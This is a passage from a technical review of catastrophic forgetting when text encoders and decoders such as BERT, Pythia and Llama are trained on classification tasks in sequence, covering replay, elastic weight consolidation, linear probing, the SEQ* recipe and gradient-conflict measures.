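Cross-entropy training explains much of the difference between the two. The gradient of the loss with respect to a label's score is p − 1 for the correct label and p for every other label, where p is the probability the model gives that label. No AG News label is correct during training on Yahoo, so every step pushes the scores of the AG News labels down.

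Suppose a headline about football gets a score of 4 for the AG News label "sports" and 1 for "world". Training on Yahoo then lowers both scores by 5, to −1 and −4, and gives Yahoo's own sports label a score of 2. A task-incremental test compares only the AG News labels, so "sports" still has the highest score and the answer is correct. A class-incremental test includes Yahoo's labels too, so Yahoo's sports label has the highest score and the answer is wrong, even though the encoder may have changed very little.

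In *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning*, Wu, Caccia and colleagues (2022) split CLINC150, a dataset of user requests with 150 intents, into 15 tasks of ten intents each. After plain sequential training, BERT's accuracy was 15.1% in the class-incremental test and 51.2% in the task-incremental test. With joint training, it was 95.7% and 97.1%, respectively.

A model that was perfect on the last task and guessed on the other fourteen would score about 7% in the class-incremental test and 16% in the task-incremental one, where guessing is easier because there are fewer labels. BERT scored far above both figures. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that uses one set of weights for all its layers, scored 6.0% and 15.2%, so it seems to have lost practically everything from the earlier tasks, even when the tester revealed the task.

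The five-dataset benchmark shows a similar gap across studies. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base on the same datasets and told the model at test time which task each example belonged to. Average accuracy was 78.4% just after learning each dataset and 67.6% at the end. The class-incremental rerun ended at 37.8%, so knowing the task removes roughly three quarters of the apparent loss, though this is only an estimate because the two studies used somewhat different dataset orders and training code.

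Retraining the output layer has a comparable effect. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee et al. (2026) retrained only the output layers of sequentially trained networks, which closed about three quarters of the gap to joint training. Tao et al. and Zheng et al. also find that the network retains much more than its final predictions suggest.

Someone who uses one encoder to classify both sentiment and topic normally knows which of the two they want, so the task-incremental figure is the relevant one. The class-incremental figure matters for a system with a single, growing list of labels, such as an assistant that keeps gaining new intents.

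### Pre-training, encoder size and longer sequences

Pre-training greatly reduces forgetting. Mehta and colleagues trained DistilBERT on the five datasets, starting from either its usual pre-trained weights or random ones, and kept everything else the same. Average forgetting was 16.7 points with pre-training and 36.7 without. The pre-trained network forgot less even though it initially learned each dataset better (77.7 against 73.6).

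They attribute this to the shape of the loss around the weights that training finds. If w1 are the weights after task 1 and w2 the weights after task 2, then the increase in loss on task 1 is approximately

L1(w2) − L1(w1) ≈ ½ (w2 − w1)ᵀ H (w2 − w1)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L1 at w1, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards. In a flat region, the same movement of the weights does less damage. The direct evidence for text is modest. Their measure of sharpness on the five datasets was 28.3 with pre-training and 32.7 without in a narrow neighbourhood, and 129 against 214 in a wider one. They speak of a reduction by an order of magnitude, but only their image experiments come near that.

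Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat regions, gives better support. It computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, and it reduced BERT-base's forgetting from 13.6 to 9.5 points. It requires a second gradient computation at every step.

Mehta and colleagues also built a sequence of 15 datasets. The table shows results for plain sequential training with the task known at test time, averaged over five orderings of the datasets.

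| Encoder | Forgetting, 5 datasets | Forgetting, 15 datasets | Final accuracy, 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 16.7 | 18.8 | 47.0 |
| BERT-base | 13.6 | 19.2 | 52.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9.5 | 21.0 | 55.5 |
| BERT-Large | 10.2 | 23.4 | 53.8 |

The larger or better pre-trained encoders forgot less on five datasets but more on fifteen, although the paper's summary reports less forgetting for RoBERTa on both. They forgot more on fifteen partly because they reached higher accuracy when they first learned each task, with BERT-Large averaging 75.7 and DistilBERT 64.4. RoBERTa still had the best final accuracy.

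The longer sequence differs from the shorter one in more than length. It has at most 14,000 training examples per dataset instead of 115,000, and it adds quite different tasks, such as judging grammar and putting sentences in order. Forgetting might have increased just as much with only five datasets of that kind.

Wu and colleagues found little difference between encoders, except that ALBERT did poorly. BERT and RoBERTa had nearly equal results in the class-incremental test on CLINC150, at 15.1% and 14.9%.

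They also measured the loss of accuracy at each layer of BERT, by averaging the vectors of each class and assigning every test text to the class with the nearest average. After plain sequential training, accuracy had dropped in the middle layers as well as the last. All of these scores are somewhat too high because the averages included the test texts themselves, about 20 per class on CLINC150, but the drop in the middle layers still shows that training changes more than the output layer.

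### Replay: a little old data goes a long way

Replay in the five-dataset benchmark works as follows:

1. During training, the program saves examples with their labels.
2. After every 10,000 new examples, it draws 100 saved ones at random.
3. It makes one ordinary gradient update on those 100 and then returns to the new data.

Over the whole benchmark, 1% replay amounts to about 57 replay updates among some 18,000 ordinary ones. In the rerun, these updates raised average accuracy from 37.8 to 69.1 and lowered accuracy on the latest dataset by only 0.3 points. 57 updates seem too few to teach BERT four datasets again from scratch, so it must have retained most of what it needed.

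The 1% is how often the model revisits old examples, not the share of examples stored. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues stored all of them in their main experiments, but plain replay doesn't need this much storage. When Wang and colleagues stored a random 1% of the examples, or about 5,750 texts, accuracy was 69.2, the same as with everything stored. Storing even fewer can help when the task is known at test time. Mehta and colleagues kept one example per class and cut DistilBERT's forgetting on the five datasets from 16.7 to 9.4 points.

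For each test text, MbPA++ finds the 32 most similar stored examples, takes 30 gradient steps on them, predicts a label and then discards the changes to the model. Predictions for the 38,000 test texts took 66.6 hours on one graphics processor, or about six seconds per text. This adaptation also lowered accuracy on the latest dataset from 81.8 to 78.6. According to *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (2022), later studies cut back on it or dropped it because it is slow.

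Meta-MbPA instead adapts once for the whole test set, taking 30 steps on random batches of 32 stored examples, which is in effect a brief round of joint training at the end. Earlier training prepares the model for this adaptation. Each update first takes a trial step on stored examples, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better after such a step. With 1% of the examples stored, Meta-MbPA reached an accuracy of 77.3, only a point below separate models, and the predictions took 2.9 hours.

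Removing the training change lowered accuracy more (to 73.1) than removing the final adaptation (to 75.9). The choice of stored examples made little difference as long as they were representative. Choosing them at random gave 76.8, while storing the texts with the most uncertain predictions gave 62.7.

*Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) reports an accuracy of 75.2 with 5% of the examples stored. Its method replays old data every 101 updates, while plain replay does so every 600. Making plain replay more frequent narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so frequency explains only part of the method's advantage.

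Privacy can limit the use of replay, which needs real texts with their labels. If these are customer emails or medical notes, the stored copies are subject to the same access and deletion rules as the original dataset, so an organisation that has to delete the dataset can no longer replay it. Storage is rarely a problem, since 5,750 short texts take up only a few megabytes.

### Elastic weight consolidation

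Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) avoids storing texts. It records which weights mattered for the old task and penalises changes to them:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i, the weight's Fisher information, measures its importance. To estimate F_i, the program runs through the old data again, takes the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weight for each example, and averages the squares. A weight that hardly affected the old predictions gets a value near zero, so the penalty barely restricts how much it can change.

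The penalty approximates the old loss, which the program can no longer compute. Near θ*, that loss is approximately quadratic, with curvature H. For BERT-base, H would have 110 million rows and columns, so EWC estimates only its diagonal. This treats each weight's effect on the loss as independent of the other weights, which is rarely true in a neural network.

At best, EWC can recover the joint-training solution, but if the tasks conflict, it can only shift loss from one to the other. The one-weight model from earlier illustrates this. Task 1 has its lowest loss at t = 1 and a curvature of 1, so F = 1. Training on task 2 with the penalty minimises (t + 1)²/2 + λ(t − 1)²/2, which gives t = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). With λ = 1, t is 0 and both tasks have a loss of 0.5, as in joint training. With λ = 9, t is 0.8, and the loss is 0.02 on task 1 but 1.62 on task 2.

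Measured gains from EWC are smaller than those from replay, and sometimes there are none:

| Test | Plain | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets, task unknown, BERT-base: accuracy | 37.8 | 51.3 | 69.1 |
| Five datasets, task known, DistilBERT: forgetting | 16.7 | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| CLINC150, task unknown, BERT: accuracy | 15.1 | 12.1 | 82.1 |
| CLINC150, task known, BERT: accuracy | 51.2 | 41.7 | 92.0 |

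The CLINC150 figures come from Wu and colleagues, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues. The first row is for Online EWC, a variant that keeps one running penalty instead of a separate one for each task.

EWC has a particular weakness when the task is unknown. Its penalty barely limits the growth of output weights for labels that haven't appeared yet, because those weights had little importance for earlier tasks. Replay addresses this directly by sometimes making the old labels correct answers again.

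EWC also had a limited benefit in a recent test on GLUE. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base on RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2 in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% under full fine-tuning, and 16.4%, 16.2% and 15.5% with EWC at λ of 100, 1,000 and 5,000. The EWC runs used different random seeds, so the comparison is loose, but forgetting was only 0.9 percentage points lower with a penalty fifty times stronger.

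EWC also takes up far more storage than a small replay store. For BERT-base, it keeps an old value and an importance for each weight, which comes to 220 million numbers, or about 880 megabytes. Choosing λ sensibly also requires checking accuracy on the old tasks, so one still has to keep some labelled examples from them.

### Pulling weights back to their pre-trained values

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, adapt the same penalty to protect what an encoder learned in pre-training. They lack the pre-training data to estimate importance, so they replace every F_i with the same constant. The penalty becomes (γ/2) Σ_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², where θ* are the pre-trained weights, and the total loss at training step n is

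L = w(n) L_target + (1 − w(n)) (γ/2) Σ_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

w(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(n − n0)))

The weighting w(n) gradually shifts training from recovering the pre-trained weights to learning the target task. With k = 0.1 and n0 = 250, the target loss has a weight of 0.007 at step 200, 0.5 at step 250 and 0.993 at step 300. The encoder starts from random weights, and the penalty pulls it towards the pre-trained ones.

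With BERT-base, this beat ordinary fine-tuning on seven of eight GLUE tasks. The average gain was 1.1 points across all eight tasks and 1.7 points on the small datasets. Some of that gain may come from tuning, because Chen and colleagues picked the best of 20 combinations of k and n0, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have, and reported scores on the development sets.

The experiment fine-tunes on one task at a time, so it is evidence about the loss of pre-trained knowledge, not about forgetting between datasets. The penalty also shrinks almost to zero by the end of training. It pulls the encoder towards the original BERT, so if it were used unchanged in sequential training, it would pull the encoder away from what it had learned on the previous dataset.

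### Larger models still forget

Scale alone hasn't prevented forgetting. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TACRED, a dataset of 40 relations that link people and organisations to each other or to facts about them, split into eight tasks. The model's accuracy on the first task was 97.5% just after training on it, and 0% after training on one more task. This was a class-incremental test, so the zero doesn't show that the model had lost the knowledge. Across six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, final average accuracy was between 35% and 44% and didn't improve steadily with size.

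Freezing the Llama model after the first task and training only the output layer raised its final accuracy from 37.6% to 66.9%. The paper's method, DeltaHippo, reached 77.4% while updating every weight. After each task, it records the directions in which the inputs to each layer varied and restricts later updates along those directions. On encoders, DeltaHippo beat plain sequential training by 39 to 77 points.

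The method stores no texts, which helps with privacy. But for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, its records take up 11 to 12 gigabytes after eight tasks and 24 to 26 gigabytes after fifteen. Each training step also takes about 30% longer.

Average accuracy can also hide which relations account for the remaining loss. Some TACRED relations differ in a single word, such as a person's city of residence and city of death, and models tend to confuse the one learned earlier with the one learned later. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, DeltaHippo ended with 77% accuracy on eight such earlier relations, while the other methods ended with between 1% and 63%.

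## Probing studies: what the encoder keeps and what the head loses

When accuracy on an old task collapses after sequential training, the encoder may have lost information that the task needs, or the classification head may no longer fit an encoder that still has it. Probing can roughly separate these two causes. In the text studies so far, most of the accuracy loss comes from the head, but the encoder also loses some information, especially if it is small.

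### How probing works

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on a frozen encoder. To probe an old task, researchers take these steps:

1. Train the encoder and head on all the tasks in sequence, and record the head's final accuracy on the old task.
2. Freeze the encoder and set the original head aside.
3. Run the old task's training texts through the encoder and train a new linear classifier on the resulting vectors.
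4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the old task's test texts.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, use the change in a probe's accuracy from before to after a new task as a measure of forgetting in the encoder. If P(T, j) is the probe's accuracy on task j at the end, the gap to the single-task baseline splits into two parts:

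s(j) − a(T, j) = [s(j) − P(T, j)] + [P(T, j) − a(T, j)]

The first part is an estimate of what the encoder lost, and the second is what a new head can recover.

A head can fail even when the encoder loses nothing. Suppose an encoder gives every sports story the vector (3, 1) and every business story (1, 3), and the head's weights are (1, 0) for sports and (0, 1) for business. A sports story then scores 3 for sports and 1 for business. Training on another task rotates all the vectors by 90 degrees, so sports stories become (−1, 3) and business stories (−3, 1). The old head labels both as business. But the two kinds of story are as far apart as before, and a new head with weights (0, 1) for sports and (−1, 0) for business classifies them all correctly.

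### BERT after five datasets

In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) probed BERT-base on the five-dataset benchmark. They trained it without replay in each of the four usual orders, then trained a new probe for each dataset on all of its training examples. The probes averaged 75.9%, 76.8%, 75.2% and 76.8% for the four orders, against 78.9% for joint training. In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, the original head averaged 37.8% across the same orders.

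Only part of this improvement comes from the new head. Each probe also chooses only among the labels of one dataset, while the original head chose among all 33. The result from Mehta and colleagues helps separate the two effects, because they kept the original head but told the model the task.

| BERT-base on the five datasets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sequential training, original head, task unknown | 37.8 |
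| Sequential training, original head, task known | 67.6 |
| Sequential training, new probes | 76.1 |
| Separate model for each dataset | 78.8 |

The first and last rows differ by 41 points. Knowing the task recovers about 30 of those points, and a new head recovers another 8 or 9. The other 3 or so are due to information missing from the encoder. This split is rough because the rows come from different studies.

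Tao and colleagues also probed BERT before any fine-tuning, and this baseline averaged 60.7%. Fine-tuning a separate model for each dataset therefore adds about 18 points, of which about 15 are still there after sequential training. The loss is uneven, however:

| Dataset | BERT before fine-tuning | After all five, worst order | After all five, best order | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 | 90.9 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
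| Amazon | 42.3 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| DBPedia | 86.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Yahoo | 51.2 | 64.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Yelp | 43.4 | 56.4 | 63.0 | 62.8 |

The score on Yahoo fell by 10.7 points after the model was fine-tuned on AG News, Amazon and Yelp. That drop is nearly half of the 23.9 points that fine-tuning on Yahoo adds, and it is far too large to be chance with 7,600 test examples. The model did best on each dataset when that dataset came last in the training order, except for Amazon, where it did best when only Yelp followed. Amazon and Yelp have the same task.

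Small encoders lose much more, although Tao and colleagues describe the larger ones as only "a little better" at keeping old tasks. Averaged over all orders and datasets, BERT-tiny ended 8.7 points below separate models, compared with 2.8 for BERT-base and 2.0 for RoBERTa. BERT-tiny lost about half of what fine-tuning had added, which is a serious loss for anyone who needs an encoder small enough for a phone.

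### Within-task and between-task forgetting

Tao and colleagues explain the failure of the original head by distinguishing two kinds of forgetting. In within-task forgetting, the encoder no longer separates the classes of one task, such as sports and business news. In between-task forgetting, the encoder gives texts from different tasks similar vectors, so the head confuses a news story with a product review. They found little within-task forgetting and a lot of between-task forgetting.

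Their analysis relies on the fact that BERT's vectors for one class all point in nearly the same direction. They describe each class by a cone with its tip at the origin, which contains every vector x that satisfies

(x · c) / (|x| |c|) ≥ δ

where c is the cone's central axis and a larger δ makes the cone narrower. For each class, they looked for the narrowest cone that covers at least 95% of the training examples. After sequential training, the cones of old tasks had rotated into the region of the latest task, but the cones within each old task remained apart. A head that knows the task can still work with such vectors, while a head with all 33 labels tends to pick one from the latest dataset.

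They also tested whether this rotation keeps similar texts together. After training BERT on AG News, they trained it on 30,000 Amazon reviews and compared each news story's position within its class with the positions of its former nearest neighbours. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.84 for three of the four news classes and about 0.5 for the fourth. So stories that started close together tended to stay close, which is why a new probe can still separate the classes.

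Tao and colleagues found that replaying old news stories during training on Amazon undid much of the rotation. The stories' vectors turned back towards the head's weights for their classes, while the weights hardly moved. Shifting whole groups of vectors back should take little training, which may explain why so few replay updates restore so much accuracy.

### Fifteen rounds of intent classification

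*Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) studied both encoders and decoders. The decoders, mainly from the Pythia family, learned the 150 intents of CLINC150 in 15 rounds of ten. Their average accuracy on the intents learned so far fell from about 98% to 10%, but the accuracy of linear probes barely changed after the first round. For Pythia-410m, a probe still scored 91.1% after the last round.

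Each of these probes had to choose among all 150 intents without knowing the round, so the intents from different rounds must have remained largely separable. This suggests that the overlap found by Tao and colleagues is less of an obstacle than it looks, since a linear classifier can separate most of the vectors in two cones that partly overlap. The datasets also differ, so the findings may not actually conflict.

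Zheng and colleagues then examined the head, where each label has its own row of weights, called a class vector here. They measured the angles between the class vectors and the average text vector of every class, first when the model had just learned a label and again after later rounds. These angles changed a lot in the original head but little in new probes trained after each round. The class vectors of new labels were not longer than those of old labels, so the model didn't predict new labels over old ones simply because their weights were larger. The old class vectors drifted in the same way in BERT-Large.

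These measurements show that the head no longer matched the text vectors, but not that the mismatch caused the loss of accuracy. Freezing parts of the model is a better test of the cause. The table shows final accuracy on CLINC150 for Pythia-410m, with no stored examples and the task unknown.

| What stays frozen | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 |
| Encoder only | 6.1 |
| Old class vectors only | 64.3 |
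| Encoder and old class vectors | 62.7 |
| Both, after training the whole model on the first round | 76.0 |
| The same, with class vectors reserved for future intents | 84.5 |

For Pythia, "encoder" means the whole network below the classification head. Accuracy still collapsed to 6.1% with the encoder frozen, so changes in the head are enough to cause the whole collapse. Freezing the old class vectors prevented most of the collapse, even though the rest of the network kept changing.

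### The SEQ* recipe

The last two rows of the table are versions of SEQ*, the training recipe that Zheng and colleagues built from these findings:

1. Train the whole model briefly on the first task, for one pass over the data with BERT or three with a decoder.
2. Freeze the encoder permanently.
3. Train a new head for each later task, and freeze it before the next task begins.
4. If the task is unknown at test time and no old examples are available, use a cosine head.
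5. Optionally, include class vectors for future labels from the start, which requires knowing how many there will be.

A cosine head divides the usual score, w · h, by the lengths of the class vector w and the text vector h, so the score depends only on the angle between them. Once the old class vectors are frozen, new labels therefore can't score higher just because their class vectors are longer. The version of SEQ* that scored 76.0% on CLINC150 with a cosine head scored 19.1% with an ordinary head.

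Zheng and colleagues used BERT-base with ordinary heads and allowed each method to store one example per class. The next table shows final accuracy when the model is not told the task. Topic3 combines classes from AG News, DBPedia and Yahoo, Banking77 contains customer requests to a bank, and FewRel, like TACRED, contains relations between entities.

| Method | Topic3 | CLINC150 | Banking77 | FewRel | TACRED |
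|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 51.9 | 63.1 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| Freeze old class vectors | 53.9 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 46.1 | 45.7 |
| Freeze encoder and old class vectors from the start | 61.8 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| SEQ* | 63.1 | 69.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 | 40.6 |

SEQ* beat replay on all five datasets, by an average of about ten points. But freezing only the old class vectors did nearly as well on average, and better on CLINC150 and TACRED. Freezing the encoder from the start did worse than replay on four of the five datasets, so BERT needs at least a short period of training before its vectors are good enough.

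SEQ* is also less accurate than training a separate LoRA module for each task when the task is known. With BERT-base, SEQ* scored 96.7% on CLINC150 and 86.5% on FewRel, while separate LoRA modules scored 98.5% and 94.0%. The 7.5-point gap on FewRel is a sign that the encoder had more to learn after the first ten relations. According to Zheng and colleagues, SEQ* is weakest when later tasks require new knowledge or have labels that overlap with old ones, such as "Sci/Tech" in AG News and "Computers & Internet" in Yahoo.

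Replay protects the encoder better than the head. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) compares the two across several datasets and architectures. A small store of old examples was enough to keep the classes separable in the encoder, but keeping the head accurate required a much larger one. The difference was much smaller when each task had its own head. Pre-trained models lost almost nothing in the encoder, even with very little replay.

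### How far to trust a probe

A probe can score well on an old task even if the encoder retained nothing from fine-tuning on it. The probe is trained on the old task's data, which may no longer be available to the model in use, and it may be learning the task afresh from vectors that were already useful before fine-tuning. The proper baseline is therefore a probe trained on the same encoder before any fine-tuning.

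On CLINC150, this comparison weakens the result considerably. Pythia-410m had a probe accuracy of 91.1% before training on any intents and 91.1% after all 15 rounds. Training did not lower probe accuracy, but it had not raised it either, so there was no gain to forget. Zheng and colleagues also found high probe accuracy on this dataset in models that started from random weights. This can happen because a random network still gives different words different vectors, and a few distinctive words are often enough to identify an intent such as booking a flight.

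FewRel is a better test because the model had to learn it. Probe accuracy for Pythia-410m rose from 52.2% before training to 77.4% after sequential training. It reached 81.5% with a method that has the model generate imitations of old examples and rehearse them. So the encoder accumulated useful knowledge over the sequence, but its probe accuracy ended about four points lower than it could have. BERT also had to learn the tasks in the five-dataset benchmark, since its probe accuracy ended about 15 points above its starting level.

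A later paper from the same group, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), describes a way to rule out relearning. The researchers trained a language model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on questions about the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

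After this second round of training, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half, where it scored 96%. The model could not infer one person's birthday from another's, so it must have kept the facts and lost only the ability to answer with them. They call this spurious forgetting. The test would be hard to repeat with sentiment or topic classification, because training on half of the examples also helps the model classify the other half.

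A follow-up paper, *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025), reports a detector that identifies spurious forgetting during training with 86% to 91% accuracy. The detector was built for decoders and depends on their first few output tokens, so it cannot be applied directly to a classification head, which produces label scores instead of text.

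The remaining gap of two to four points in Tao's experiment might not come from forgetting either. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, argue that networks learn better features when they see all the data together. They split image datasets into four random parts, trained a network on one part after another, and saved a copy after each. A probe on the vectors from all four copies could use everything the network had ever learned, but it still did worse than a probe on a network trained at each stage on all the data so far.

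This explanation probably doesn't account for much of the gap in BERT. Separate models, which never see two datasets together, averaged 78.8% on the five datasets, and joint training averaged 78.9%. Seeing the datasets together therefore barely helped, and most of the gap more likely comes from damage during later training. Hess and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch, and they expect the effect to matter less when fine-tuning makes only small changes to a pre-trained model.

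All of these text studies probe sequentially trained models. Their results explain little about why a jointly trained model might fall short of the single-task baseline, since joint training updates every head until the end and none goes out of date. But a new grammar probe on MT-DNN's frozen encoder, for example, would show whether the encoder or the head caused the model's drop on CoLA.

### Damage inside the network

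Some of the loss occurs in the encoder as well as the head. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy had fallen in BERT's middle layers as well as its last, and accuracy on Yahoo was still 10.7 points lower with a new probe. Zheng, Qiu and Ma also report some loss in BERT-base on named entity recognition, which labels single words rather than whole texts and so makes different demands on the encoder. On OntoNotes5, the probe's F1 score was 71.9 after plain sequential training and 74.1 with SEQ*. On I2B2, a set of medical records, it was 73.4 and 75.1. The researchers attribute these differences to forgetting in the encoder.

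Later training can also repair damage to the encoder. *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* (2023) tracks BERT's general knowledge of language through a sequence of tasks, using probes for properties such as the depth of a sentence's syntax tree. Training on CoLA, the grammar dataset, helped BERT recover knowledge of syntax and meaning, and on some probes it then did better than the original BERT. The effect of sequential training on the encoder therefore depends on which tasks come later as well as how many there are.

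In the experiment with invented biographies, forgetting started in the network's lowest layers. The first 150 training steps on the new people mostly undid changes from the previous task, and later steps altered these layers in new directions. Freezing them raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%. The facts were still in the model, but a new output layer alone might not have recovered them.

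The most direct evidence that shared parts of a network cause interference comes from Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four decoders, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find the parts that matter for a task, they compared each input x with a corrupted version x′ that lacks the crucial words, such as "tedious" in a film review. They then scored each connection in the network by

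importance = | average of g · (a(x) − a(x′)) |

where a is the activation at the receiving end of the connection and g is the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer with respect to that activation. A connection scores highly if the crucial words change its activation and the change affects the answer. Li and colleagues kept the top 400 connections for each task. Corrupting these lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random ones, so the method does find parts that matter.

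Fine-tuning on one task generally made the model worse at a task of a different kind, and the damage tended to be greater when more parts of the model were important to both tasks. Li and colleagues then froze these shared parts during fine-tuning. This improved performance on the other task by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and tasks they tested.

Overlap is still a poor predictor of the damage in any one case. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Yelp reviews, its score on one translation dataset fell by 83%. Fine-tuning it on that translation dataset lowered its Yelp accuracy by only 6%, though the overlap was about 26% both times. Yelp and SST-2, both sentiment datasets, overlapped by about 40%, and training on either one improved performance on the other. Overlap seems to help when the tasks are alike and to hurt when they are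 not.

The freezing experiment is also weaker evidence for classification than the range of 2% to 84% suggests. Sentiment was the task at risk in only one of the nine combinations, and the gain there was 2%. The results don't include a run with the same number of randomly chosen parts frozen, so some of the benefit may come from changing less of the network. Li and colleagues measured the damage against the pre-trained model, so they tested the loss of existing abilities rather than of a task learned in earlier fine-tuning. They also didn't test two different classification tasks, such as sentiment and topic, on one encoder.

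Their other main finding is that the layers that changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones that mattered most for the task. A large change in a model's vectors can therefore be harmless, like the rotation in the sports and business example, while a small one can do damage if it occurs in a layer that matters for the task. This is a problem for Wang's detector, which counts forgetting as real when the vectors have moved by more than a fixed amount.

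## Measuring conflicting updates between tasks

Researchers use accuracy tables and probes to evaluate a model after training, but they can also compare the gradients of different tasks during training. These measurements only partly support the popular explanation that opposing gradients cause negative transfer. Opposing gradients can slow training, but they poorly predict which tasks end up with lower test accuracy.

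### What one update does to another task

Let g_i be the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the shared weights θ. A training step of size h on task j moves the weights to θ − h g_j. Over a short enough distance the loss changes almost linearly, so

L_i(θ − h g_j) ≈ L_i(θ) − h (g_i · g_j)

The dot product g_i · g_j multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A step for task j also lowers the loss on task i if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. With g_i = (1, 0) and g_j = (−0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.5, and a step of size 0.1 on task j raises task i's loss by about 0.05.

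In joint training, each step follows the sum of all the gradients, so

change in L_i ≈ −h ( |g_i|² + Σ_{j≠i} g_i · g_j )

The term |g_i|² is task i's own contribution, which always lowers its loss. A joint step harms task i only if the negative products with the other tasks' gradients outweigh this term. In the example, the task's own term is 1 and the other task's is −0.5, so task i still improves, but half as fast as it would alone.

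In sequential training, the old task contributes nothing to the update, so it has no term of its own to offset a negative product. A model can therefore do well on a set of tasks when trained on them together and badly when trained on them in sequence. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for four reasoning tasks in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Supervised training on mixed data raised accuracy by an average of 7.4%, while supervised training in stages lowered it by 23.1%.

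### Forgetting starts with a dot product of zero

The formula seems to fail when sequential training switches tasks. If the model has fully learned task 1, the gradient of task 1 is zero, and so is its dot product with any other gradient. In the one-weight model from earlier, training on task 1 ends at t = 1, where g1 = 0 and g2 = 2. A step of size 0.1 on task 2 then moves t to 0.8 and raises the loss on task 1 from 0 to 0.02.

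This rise comes from the curvature term in Mehta and colleagues' formula for forgetting, which the linear formula leaves out. For one step on task j, it is

½ h² g_jᵀ H_i g_j

where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of L_i. In the example it gives ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02, which is the whole rise. At t = 0.8 the gradients are −0.2 and 1.8, and their product is negative. So a researcher who measures conflict just after task 1 finds none, and one who measures it a step later does.

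Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, checked this in real networks. The linear term, calculated at the old task's final weights, captured little of the forgetting, while the curvature term captured its early rise. They split that term into three factors:

rise in old loss ≈ ½ · α · |Δ|² · c

Here Δ is the change in the weights, c is the average curvature of the old loss over all directions, and α is the ratio of the curvature along Δ to that average. A random change to the weights has an α of about 1. The updates from new tasks had an α of around 1,000, so they raised the old loss about a thousand times as much as random changes of the same size. Nearly 10% of an update lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old loss curves most sharply.

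Their explanation is that training on the old task leaves weight matrices that pass on signals strongly in only a few directions. The new task's gradients pass through the same matrices, so they end up in those directions, which are also the ones the old task is most sensitive to. The proof covers only the first step of training on the new task, in networks without nonlinear layers.

The experiments mostly used images, so it is unclear how far this applies to text encoders. In the one test with text, a network learned to classify images and then trained on the film reviews in SST-2. The updates still aligned with the sensitive directions, even though the two kinds of data have almost nothing in common. But SST-2 was the new task, so the test did not measure forgetting of a text task. If text encoders behave the same way, this could explain the part of BERT's forgetting that training a new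 head cannot undo. It might also help explain the weak results of EWC, whose diagonal estimate of curvature can miss a sensitive direction that involves many weights.

### Direction, size and capacity

The usual measure of conflict in direction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

cos(g_i, g_j) = (g_i · g_j) / (|g_i| |g_j|)

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when this is below zero. They measure similarity in size with

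2 |g_i| |g_j| / (|g_i|² + |g_j|²)

which is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other.

A difference in size can turn a harmless conflict between gradients into a harmful one. For example, if g1 = (10, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1), their size similarity is 0.28 and their sum is (9, 1). A small gradient descent step using this sum raises task 2's loss at a rate of 8. Scaling task 1's loss down by a factor of ten leaves the angle between the gradients unchanged, but the sum becomes (0, 1), and a small step now lowers task 2's loss at a rate of 1. Rescaling losses, as *Muppet* did by dividing each one by log n, can therefore remove some of the harm.

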